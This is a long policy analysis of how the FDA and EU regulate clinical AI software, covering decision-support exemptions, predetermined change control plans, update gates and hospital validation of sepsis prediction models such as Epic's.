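- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

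None of these four conditions directly concerns how much harm a wrong answer could do, so a tool that suggests a dangerous drug can meet all of them.

The FDA revised its guidance on the conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. The agency now says it will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. One of its examples is a tool that recommends a specific approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives another example, software that estimates the risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographic information. According to Covington, the FDA has not changed its reading of the statute on single recommendations and has only chosen not to enforce it. The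 agency could presumably start enforcing it without a new law. For a hospital, this has the same effect as an exemption, since no reviewer has examined the model.

Software that gives urgent advice is still subject to FDA review. Cooley lists software whose recommendations need an immediate response, for instance within 24 hours, among the FDA's examples of devices, and a sepsis flag fits that description. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, which is harder to resist when there is no time to check. Cooley objects that the agency's only citation for this is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The citation is weak evidence, but Price's account of clinicians too busy to double-check also supports the concern.

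The guidance does not address AI directly, so a company whose model finds its own patterns in thousands of records must work out how a physician could review the basis for a recommendation. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA also withdrew its older guidance on the clinical evaluation of software the next day.

Models that hospitals build for themselves often escape review for a different reason. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the duty to file a 510(k) applies to anyone who proposes to put a device into interstate commerce for commercial distribution. That arguably excludes a hospital that builds a model for its own patients and doesn't sell it. If a company later sells the same model to other hospitals, and it meets the definition of a device, the company needs clearance, even though patients at the first hospital faced the same risks without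 it.

FDA device regulation covers some generative tools but not others. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists clinical documentation, care coordination and patient outreach as uses that may fall outside FDA jurisdiction. Under the January guidance, the agency may also choose not to regulate software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation, if the software does not analyse the image itself. According to the CITI Program, decision support for patients is generally still a device because the exemption covers only tools for professionals.

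Few generative products have been through review. The Medical Futurist counted none on the FDA's list, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one possible exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the clinical content. The two sources may disagree only about whether that counts as generative AI.

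### A petition to replace review with monitoring

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology AI from the 510(k) requirement. An earlier proposal would have permanently exempted many radiology AI products, but the Biden administration withdrew it in April 2021, according to the American College of Radiology's *HHS Rejects Former Secretary 510(k) Exemption Proposals* (2021).

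Under the petition, a company with one clearance for triage software could have launched further triage products without a new 510(k). The other three types would have counted as one group, so a company cleared only for software that detects suspicious spots could also have sold software that helps judge whether those spots are cancer. In return, companies would have had to run a postmarket plan and meet requirements for transparency and user training.

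Harrison.ai argued that delay also harms patients. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company's paper, says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States and that the country could have a shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. These figures come from an interested party, but it is a real problem when an X-ray goes unread until morning because there are too few tools or radiologists.

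By law, a petition of this kind succeeds automatically if the FDA fails to respond within 180 days. Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The radiologists' society RSNA acknowledged the problems the petition described but called the exemption an inadequate and potentially harmful solution.

In its refusal of 1 April 2026, the FDA concentrated on one factor in deciding on an exemption, which is whether users can readily detect changes that affect safety before anyone comes to harm. The petition said that radiologists could do this by looking at the images. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown when the software gives its answer. In breast screening, a physician may need a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one. Lauren Nicola, a radiologist and chief medical officer of the AI company RevealDx, similarly says in Rad AI's *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals.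 Who Is Watching Its Safety?* that doctors can check some tools' answers right away, but not others'.

The FDA also denied that one clearance proves a company competent to develop the next product. It objected that each company would assess its own product's risk and choose a plan to match, and that the agency would have no way to evaluate that plan. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, the agency also argued that it had no legal power to grant the exemption. It pointed companies towards predetermined change control plans instead.

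Every submission under one product code went on hold, and the FDA and Harrison.ai interpret this differently. The FDA concludes that experienced companies still submit inadequate tests. Harrison.ai thinks the evidence standard itself should be reviewed, and wants the agency to consider tests of the software alone in place of expensive studies in which several clinicians read the same cases.

The holds could mean either that review protected patients by making companies correct real faults, or that it delayed useful products while companies reran an analysis just to satisfy a reviewer. Settling this would require a record of what changed between submission and clearance. Harrison.ai complains that companies remove findings or narrow a product's use in response to the FDA, and that the agency does not systematically track this. Such a record would also fill a gap in the recall studies, which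 cover only devices that passed review and so cannot count the failures that review prevented.

### The FDA's proposals for generative devices

Four months after refusing the petition, FDA itself raised the possibility of relying more on monitoring. Its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and changes no policy. FDA requested comments by 19 October. The paper addresses the practical problem that a device has too many possible outputs to test one by one if it accepts any question and can answer the same one differently each time.

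The paper would rank each function by how independently it acts and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. Innolitics reports the paper's examples:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

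Functions that act under a clinician's supervision fall between these extremes. The FDA would judge advice by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. A conversation can also become more directive as it goes on. Sending too many or too few people to hospital would count as a failure.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to an existing standard for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Greater independence means less oversight, so errors are more likely to reach a patient. But if clinicians tend to accept whatever the software advises, advice is closer to action than the framework suggests. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also notes that the FDA's discussion paper does not explain which functions count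 as devices, how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

Testing would begin with benchmarking, meaning standard tests of the finished product as patients or clinicians would use it, rather than of the underlying language model alone. The paper lists ten areas to test, from recognising emergencies and calculating doses to handling rephrased questions and different accents. A known weakness of public test sets is that the answers may be in the model's training data. Companies would set their pass marks in advance, and graders, including any language models used for grading, would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer.

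Good benchmark results do not guarantee good care, so clinical confirmation would follow. The options, from roughly least to most rigorous, are a test on past patients' data, shadow deployment (running the device in a live clinic without letting it affect care), sessions with actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the agency might compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician.

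Lenz regards most of this as ordinary verification and validation under new names. She thinks the paper skips the earlier problem of how a company should specify what a device with such variable outputs is supposed to do. Without a specification, it is hard to justify any particular pass mark.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks at authorisation in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, or watch for drift. The paper leaves open how manufacturers and hospitals would divide this work.

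A simple case shows what the exchange involves. If a test includes *n* patients with a condition and the device catches a share *p* of them, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a device's sensitivity is estimated at 80% from 60 cases, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With 240 cases, it is about 5. The FDA could clear the device on 60 cases and require the company to collect the other 180 in use. If 3% of patients have the condition, finding those 180 cases will take about 6,000 patients, all of whose care will involve a device with a less certain sensitivity. The uncertainty will shrink only if someone also establishes which of those patients had the condition.

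Innolitics strongly favours exchanging premarket testing for postmarket monitoring. It argues that a premarket study captures one version of a model in one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring continues while the product is in use and can find failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells regulatory and engineering services to makers of these devices, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its point that a premarket study is only a snapshot is still sound, particularly for products built on another company's language model, which may change without the device maker's involvement.

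The FDA gave a good reply in its April refusal. If a radiologist cannot tell at the time whether the software is right, monitoring will detect an error only after biopsies or later illness reveal it. Relying more on monitoring is therefore safer where the correct answer is known quickly and errors are reversible. The August paper differs from the petition in an important way, because the FDA would still review each device before sale and could use the results as a baseline for later tests.

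Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. Earlier FDA guidance allowed postmarket data to resolve some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She adds that current quality rules require a company to verify its device again after a design change, but a generative device's performance may drift without such a change.

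The agency may also lack the necessary powers. The FDA says the paper does not address whether its ideas fit within existing law, and Lenz thinks the postmarket ideas may require new authority. The FDA already has some power. The statute lists postmarket surveillance among the special controls for class II devices, and the FDA's conditions for sepsis software include continued measurement. It is less clear whether the agency could make a clearance expire when promised data fail to arrive, as Lee and colleagues propose. Without that power, the FDA would have to act against a product that hospitals already relied on, rather than withhold permission before anyone had bought it.

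## How later changes to a model are authorised

A company that retrains a cleared model may need the FDA's permission again. *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, Science, 2019) describes the dilemma this creates. If permission covers only the version the company submitted, the model becomes outdated as patients and treatments change, but if permission also covers whatever the model learns later, the version in use is no longer the one the regulator approved. Drugs rarely pose this problem because their formulas stay the same. Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to concentrate on continuously monitoring an algorithm's risks, including the risk that two similar patients get very different results.

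In the United States, a company must normally file a new 510(k) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes that follow an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP), an idea from a 2019 FDA discussion paper. The company describes the planned changes in its first application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device.

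### What goes into a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and the FDA (2025) reissued this guidance in August 2025. Most of it is recommendation, not law. A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** a short list of specific changes. The company also states how often it expects to update the model, whether people or software will release the updates, and whether every customer will get the same version.
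- **Modification protocol:** the method for each change. It covers how the company will collect data and keep test patients separate from training patients, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how the company will release it and inform users.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change compared with the unmodified device, the effect of the changes on one another, and their cumulative effect.

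A change qualifies if it is specific, the company can test it, and it is meant to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. Retraining on new data of the same type can qualify, as can supporting new equipment or improving performance in a subgroup of the original patients. The device must keep its intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company could extend software that analyses skin lesions to new smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum. It would need a new submission for a thermal camera that the plan did not mention, or for a version that patients use themselves. In another, a company could not use its plan to add detection of collapsed lungs to software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays, even if the retrained model did both equally well.

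The FDA will also consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, and suggests that companies limit how much these updates can change it.

Some changes go to all users and others to a single site. The company has to describe the local conditions that justify a site-specific change. The FDA's example is software that recommends ventilator settings. The company retrains it for patients with a particular disorder, checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events, and installs the new version only at the sites concerned. One plan could therefore cover hundreds of local versions without an FDA review of each, which partly answers Panch and colleagues' worry about volume. But local test data would be no easier to get, and a small hospital may need more than a year to collect enough sepsis cases.

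If an update fails its test, the company should record the failure and not release the update. It may retest if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The company makes that judgement itself, so a lenient company could keep retesting until a model passed. An update also loses its exemption if the company departs from the protocol. In a second version of the ventilator example, the company has to use a reference standard other than the one it described, so it needs a new submission. Releasing a significant change outside the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

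The FDA does not have to see the test results before an update reaches patients. The company keeps them in its own records. When it next files a submission for the device, it should summarise the changes, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. The FDA therefore reviews the method, and this protects patients only as far as the company applies the method honestly and the pass marks are strict enough.

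### A plan for a sepsis model

The Bayesian Health flag has no authorised plan, so this one is hypothetical. It is based on the FDA's example of intensive-care software whose manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms without a meaningful loss of sensitivity.

The only change the company lists is retraining the model once a year on new records, with the same 115 inputs, to reduce false flags. The company's staff will release the same version to every hospital. Under the protocol, test patients come from hospitals that contributed no training data, and physicians review their records as they did for the original clearance. To pass, the new version must raise significantly fewer false flags, and its sensitivity must be non-inferior to the original's with a margin of 5 percentage points, meaning that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity must lie above −5 points.

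Suppose that the test includes 300 patients with sepsis and the original version catches 240 of them. Both versions run on the same patients, so the comparison depends on the patients about whom they disagree. If only the new version catches *b* of the *n* sepsis patients and only the original catches *c*, the difference in sensitivity and its interval are approximately

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

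If the new version detects 9 patients the old one missed but misses 12 the old one detected, sensitivity falls from 80% to 79%. The interval runs from −4.0 to +2.0 points, so the update passes this part of the test. If those counts are 12 and 24, sensitivity falls to 76%. That loss is smaller than the margin, but the interval runs from −7.9 to −0.1 points, so the update fails and hospitals keep the old version.

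In its impact assessment, the company would consider whether the reduction in flags harms particular patients, such as older people who may have sepsis without a fever. After release, it would update the labelling with the new performance figures, tell the hospitals and watch for problems, and it would have criteria for going back to the old version. In the FDA's intensive-care example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, and the company needs a new submission to add that claim. A sepsis company would also need one to claim that its retrained model gave earlier warning.

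Fibresolve, the lung-disease model, has had an update of this kind. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran the old and new versions on the same 300 patients. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Both differences could be due to chance, but the new version was clearly within the plan's non-inferiority margin of 10 points.

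That margin is wide for a model that starts at 41%, because a true loss of 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the cases the original caught. The company also trained the new version on the same group of patients as the old one, and the test patients came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. The test is decent evidence that the new version is no worse on those patients, but it can't show whether the model has kept up with current patients, which was the reason for allowing updates.

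### How many devices have a plan

Few companies use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The share seems to be rising, since IntuitionLabs' count for 2025 alone was about 10%.

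Not every plan had a full public description. Of the 43, 90% had a public list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Most of the planned changes were retraining, support for more equipment and optimisation of the algorithm. The documentation scored an average of 5 out of 8 for completeness, with a range of 0 to 8. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. Companies can leave trade secrets out of public documents, so the plans themselves may contain these details, but a hospital cannot check whether they do.

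Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises device makers, suggests that companies may be put off because a plan takes a lot of work before they know whether it will save time, and because the FDA prefers to settle important points in individual consultations, which could give different companies different answers. A company also has to know in advance what it will want to change. Most AI devices on the market have no plan, so their manufacturers must still choose between making a new submission for a significant change and leaving the model as it is.

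### Small losses that add up

A model can get steadily worse even if every update passes its test. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep. A new drug can win approval if it is only slightly worse than the current one, and so can the next drug if it is only slightly worse than that. After several rounds, the latest drug may be little better than a placebo. Feng, Emerson and Simon applied the idea to medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021).

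Let *A*ₖ be the AUC after *k* updates, and suppose that each update may be at most *δ* worse than the last version. The rule then guarantees only that

$$A_k\ge A_0-k\delta$$

With *δ* = 0.01, a model that starts at 0.85 could fall to 0.75 after ten updates without failing a test. If the company compares every update with the original version instead, the limit is

$$A_k\ge A_0-\delta$$

and the AUC cannot fall below 0.84, however many updates there are.

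This is the worst case, in which every update uses up the whole margin and the tests measure performance perfectly. Real tests use samples, so an unacceptable update can pass by chance, even when it is compared with the original. If each unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing, and a company tests ten of them independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Feng, Emerson and Simon treated the approval of updates as a long series of statistical tests and simulated different policies for it. Bio-creep, the gradual decline of a model over successive approved updates, occurred regularly under simple policies that did not control the overall error rate. They also designed two policies that did, one by limiting the number of bad approvals and the other, roughly, by limiting their proportion. Both limited bio-creep and still approved most of the improvements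 that the simpler policies would have. But the guarantees depend on the patient population staying constant, and hospitals want updates largely because their patient populations change.

Comparing each update only with the original model can also let a worse version replace a better one. Suppose early updates raise the AUC from 0.85 to 0.90 and a later one drops it to 0.84. If the test allows a small drop from the original, the later version passes, although patients would be better off with the version they already have. The FDA asks companies to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, which prevents this if the margins are tight. The guidance sets no numerical margin, so the result depends on the margin each company proposes and the FDA accepts.

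The same erosion could happen between products. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a competitor that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has separately cleared an updated version, that version can serve as a predicate, and competitors can compare their products with it instead.

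### AEGIS, a worked example of an update gate

The FDA's guidance leaves the thresholds to the manufacturer. Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS, a software framework that turns a plan into explicit rules, and tried it on the sepsis model that they retrained ten times. They set aside 4,067 patients from one hospital as a permanent test set and never trained on them. After each round, AEGIS applied these rules in order:

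1. Reject the new version if its sensitivity is below 65%.
2. Send it to clinicians for review if sensitivity is below 66%, if specificity is below 60%, or if sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below the first version's 72.3%.
3. Approve it conditionally, with extra monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of the 34 monitored inputs have shifted in the latest data.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

Separately, AEGIS raises an alarm about the version already in use if that version does badly on the latest data or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. A new version can therefore be approved while the old one triggers an alarm.

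| Round | Data added | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | First hospital only | 72.3–75.3% | 92.6–93.3% | 0.922–0.924 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.922 | Approve conditionally |
| 7 | Clean data, first hospital | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0.922 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 distorted records | 69.7% | 95.6% | 0.920 | Approve, with alarm |
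| 9 | Clean data, first hospital | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.919 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 99.9% | 0.912 | Reject, with alarm |

In the last round, a rule that allowed the AUC to fall by up to 0.01 would have passed the model, whether it was compared with the previous version or the first. AEGIS caught the failure because it required a minimum sensitivity.

Some of the other decisions are harder to defend. Round 8's sensitivity was lower than round 7's and 2.6 points below the first version's, so by rule 2 it should also have gone to clinicians. Afdideh and colleagues say it passed because the small batch left the training data largely intact, but that doesn't explain the lower sensitivity. In round 9, the model flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, more than double the first version's 6.7%. Nurses would surely have noticed the increase, but AEGIS approved that version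 without review because its rules set only a loose minimum for specificity and didn't compare it with the original version's.

Each batch joined the training pool whether or not AEGIS approved the resulting model, so the 25,000 corrupted records would have remained there for the next round. A real gate would need to check the data as well as the model.

Afdideh and colleagues also applied AEGIS, with stricter rules, to a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. They scored each version by how closely its outline overlapped with the experts' (1 is a perfect match). The seventh version scored 0.742. As the team added more scans from before surgery, the next five versions scored between 0.698 and 0.723 on the fixed test set, which came from patients after treatment. The fixed floor of 0.676 alone would have let all five through, but AEGIS rejected them because they scored below the last approved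 version. This supports the FDA's request for both comparisons, although AEGIS compared the scores directly, with no allowance for chance, and might have rejected an equally good model.

All of this work used stored data. Afdideh and colleagues designed rounds 6 to 10 of the sepsis experiment to produce particular decisions, so, except in round 8, the results mostly show that the software can apply its rules. The thresholds are illustrative. The sepsis model also used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, which a real early warning system would not have. No hospital has yet shown that a gate like this stops bad updates without delaying good ones.

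### Planned changes in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. A change is exempt if the provider defined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act does not specify how detailed that description must be, whereas the FDA's guidance sets out the methods, tests and notices for each change.

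The AI Act also does not replace the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules about significant changes. The two laws differ on which changes matter, so a manufacturer could plan a change properly under the AI Act and still need a fresh assessment under device law. Afdideh and colleagues note that no EU instrument yet has an equivalent of the American plan. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork often lead companies to sell a model that stays fixed.

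The proposed reform would add predetermined change control plans to device law. These plans would cover only changes that the company could foresee when it applied, so they would not help much with a new kind of model whose weaknesses emerge in use. According to Lee and colleagues, the American system currently carries more risk after sale, when drift may go unnoticed, while the European system makes outdated models more likely to stay in use. Uptake of the plans in the United States is low, which suggests that the two systems differ less in practice than in law.

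### What a hospital learns about an update and whether it can refuse

If a device has a plan, its labelling should tell users that the plan exists and that updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. After an update, the FDA recommends that the labelling describe what changed, how the company tested it and how well the current version performs. If a hospital has its own version, the labelling should reflect that. The law lets the FDA require such labelling, and also a notice to users if a device does not work as intended under its plan.

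Users may easily miss notice of an update. Eglovitch reports that among devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% on messages in the software, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release notes (some used several methods). By those figures, only about 10 of the 43 devices had a public commitment to write to their users. If nobody at the hospital reads the revised instructions for software that staff already know, nurses could mistake an update that changes how often a sepsis flag appears for a change in their patients.

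The FDA has not given hospitals a right to refuse updates. An appendix to the guidance lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including whether users will be able to read the new labelling before an update, whether they can opt out, and whether the company has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. A company that does not let users opt out could still get its plan authorised.

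Whether a hospital can delay or refuse an update depends on its contract and on how the software runs. If the hospital installs updates itself, it can first test the new version on its own patients. If the model runs on the manufacturer's servers, as Fibresolve does, the company may be able to replace the version for every customer at once. Refusing an update also has risks and drawbacks. The old version may contain the fault that the update was meant to fix, and a manufacturer that had to support a different version at each hospital would find it harder to monitor any of them. A hospital that wants time to test updates should negotiate for advance notice and a temporary right to keep the old version before it buys the software, because otherwise the only way to refuse an update may be to stop using the tool.

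## Why performance differs between hospitals and how a hospital tests a model before use

A hospital tests a model before use to check whether results from elsewhere hold for its own patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why they may not: patients differ between places, hospitals take measurements differently, and both change over time. Staff also affect the results, because their actions feed into the model's data and determine whether an alert helps anyone.

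### Why the same model behaves differently

Prevalence alone can make the same software look good at one hospital and poor at another. A model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 has a positive predictive value of 47% at a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition. The value drops to 14% at a hospital where 2% have it, or about six false alarms for every true one.

This calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but they also depend on the patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system based in Boston. Its AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Most intensive-care patients already have abnormal readings, which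 makes it harder to pick out the ones developing sepsis.

Differences between departments can be large within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95% of clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% were in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable significantly associated with sepsis in all nine services. Significance depends partly on how many patients each service has, so these percentages probably overstate the difference. The machine learning models maintained their performance across services better than the fixed scoring rules did.

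Performance also varies with how hospitals measure patients. Scanners from different manufacturers produce different images, and some laboratories return results faster than others. The current sepsis model from Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30% at the University of Michigan. A faster blood test might help them, but a better model of the same kind would not.

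Hospitals may not even be counting the same disease. Dutta and colleagues scored one set of 198,494 encounters against three standard definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A gap of nine points between two hospitals' published results could therefore come entirely from the definition.

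Some models also use information about how staff deliver care, such as whether a physician has ordered a test. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) call these operational inputs in *All models are local* and argue that a model that uses them cannot be expected to work everywhere. They would want an explanation if a model for predicting readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

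### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan and afterwards

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had developed the model on more than 400,000 encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Price wrote in 2022 that no AI developed by a records vendor appeared to have gone through FDA premarket review, so a hospital that did not test the model was relying on Epic's own figures.

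In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the alerts were correct. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, but they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases.

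Much of the fall in AUC from around 0.80 to 0.63 may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than a failure to transfer between hospitals. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. A later study elsewhere, cited by Dutta and colleagues, used billing codes and found an AUC of 0.83.

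The timing of the predictions was a serious problem. Price suggests that the model did badly because its inputs included whether a physician had ordered antibiotics, a usual response to suspected sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second study there, which found the model no better than chance on data from before patients had received treatments or tests. Epic would not have found this fault by including more hospitals in its original validation if they had all dated the onset of sepsis in the same way.

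Performance also varied between hospitals. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies of the first model and got an AUC of 0.65. In the largest study, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. It was lowest at the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and highest at two where 4% to 5% did. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* likewise reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

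Epic replaced the model in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 definition, and lets each hospital system retrain it on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among tested encounters | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
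| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site, but the old model's AUC on these patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at its best site it did better than the new model did at Michigan. The hospital affected performance about as much as the version did. The table also shows why a hospital can't work out from prevalence alone what share of its alerts will be correct. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, yet a smaller share of Michigan's alerts were correct because the model's specificity was much lower there.

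Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising infections patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, which are more common at specialist centres. Their results may overstate the model's performance somewhat, because staff could see its alerts during the study, and an alert that prompts a physician to order cultures and antibiotics can help a patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition. But the rate of sepsis did not rise after the launch, and the old model had already been producing alerts at all four sites.

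It is less clear how much the local retraining contributed. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the standard version, without retraining, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86, at the top of Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86 and within the range at the four systems that had retrained the model. A fair comparison would run both versions on the same patients.

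Tuttle and colleagues also found that the result depended heavily on how they scored the predictions. They got the AUC of 0.86 by using one score per hospital stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients who never developed it, the highest in the whole stay. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that compares its result with a vendor's needs to know which method the vendor used.

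Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies in the meta-analysis were of its first-generation models and that it advises customers to validate models locally (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). But in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old sepsis model, while 95 were using the new one.

### Retraining an X-ray model for a new hospital

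*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined how often companies retrain authorised devices and what retraining might achieve. The researchers grouped 567 FDA authorisations into 416 devices by linking each product to earlier versions from the same company. Of these devices, 101 had been updated at least once, typically 17 months after the previous authorisation. Most updates added functions or marketing claims, and only six devices were reported to have been retrained on new data. The records run to July 2023, before change control plans became established, and public summaries may leave out some retraining.

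For the second part, the team trained its own models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. These were not FDA-authorised products. The images came from Stanford Health Care, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital in Maryland. The team trained a model at each site, tested it at the other two, retrained it on 5,000 images from a new site and tested it again at both that site and the original one.

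| Trained at | Moved to | AUC at new site, before and after retraining | AUC at original site, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
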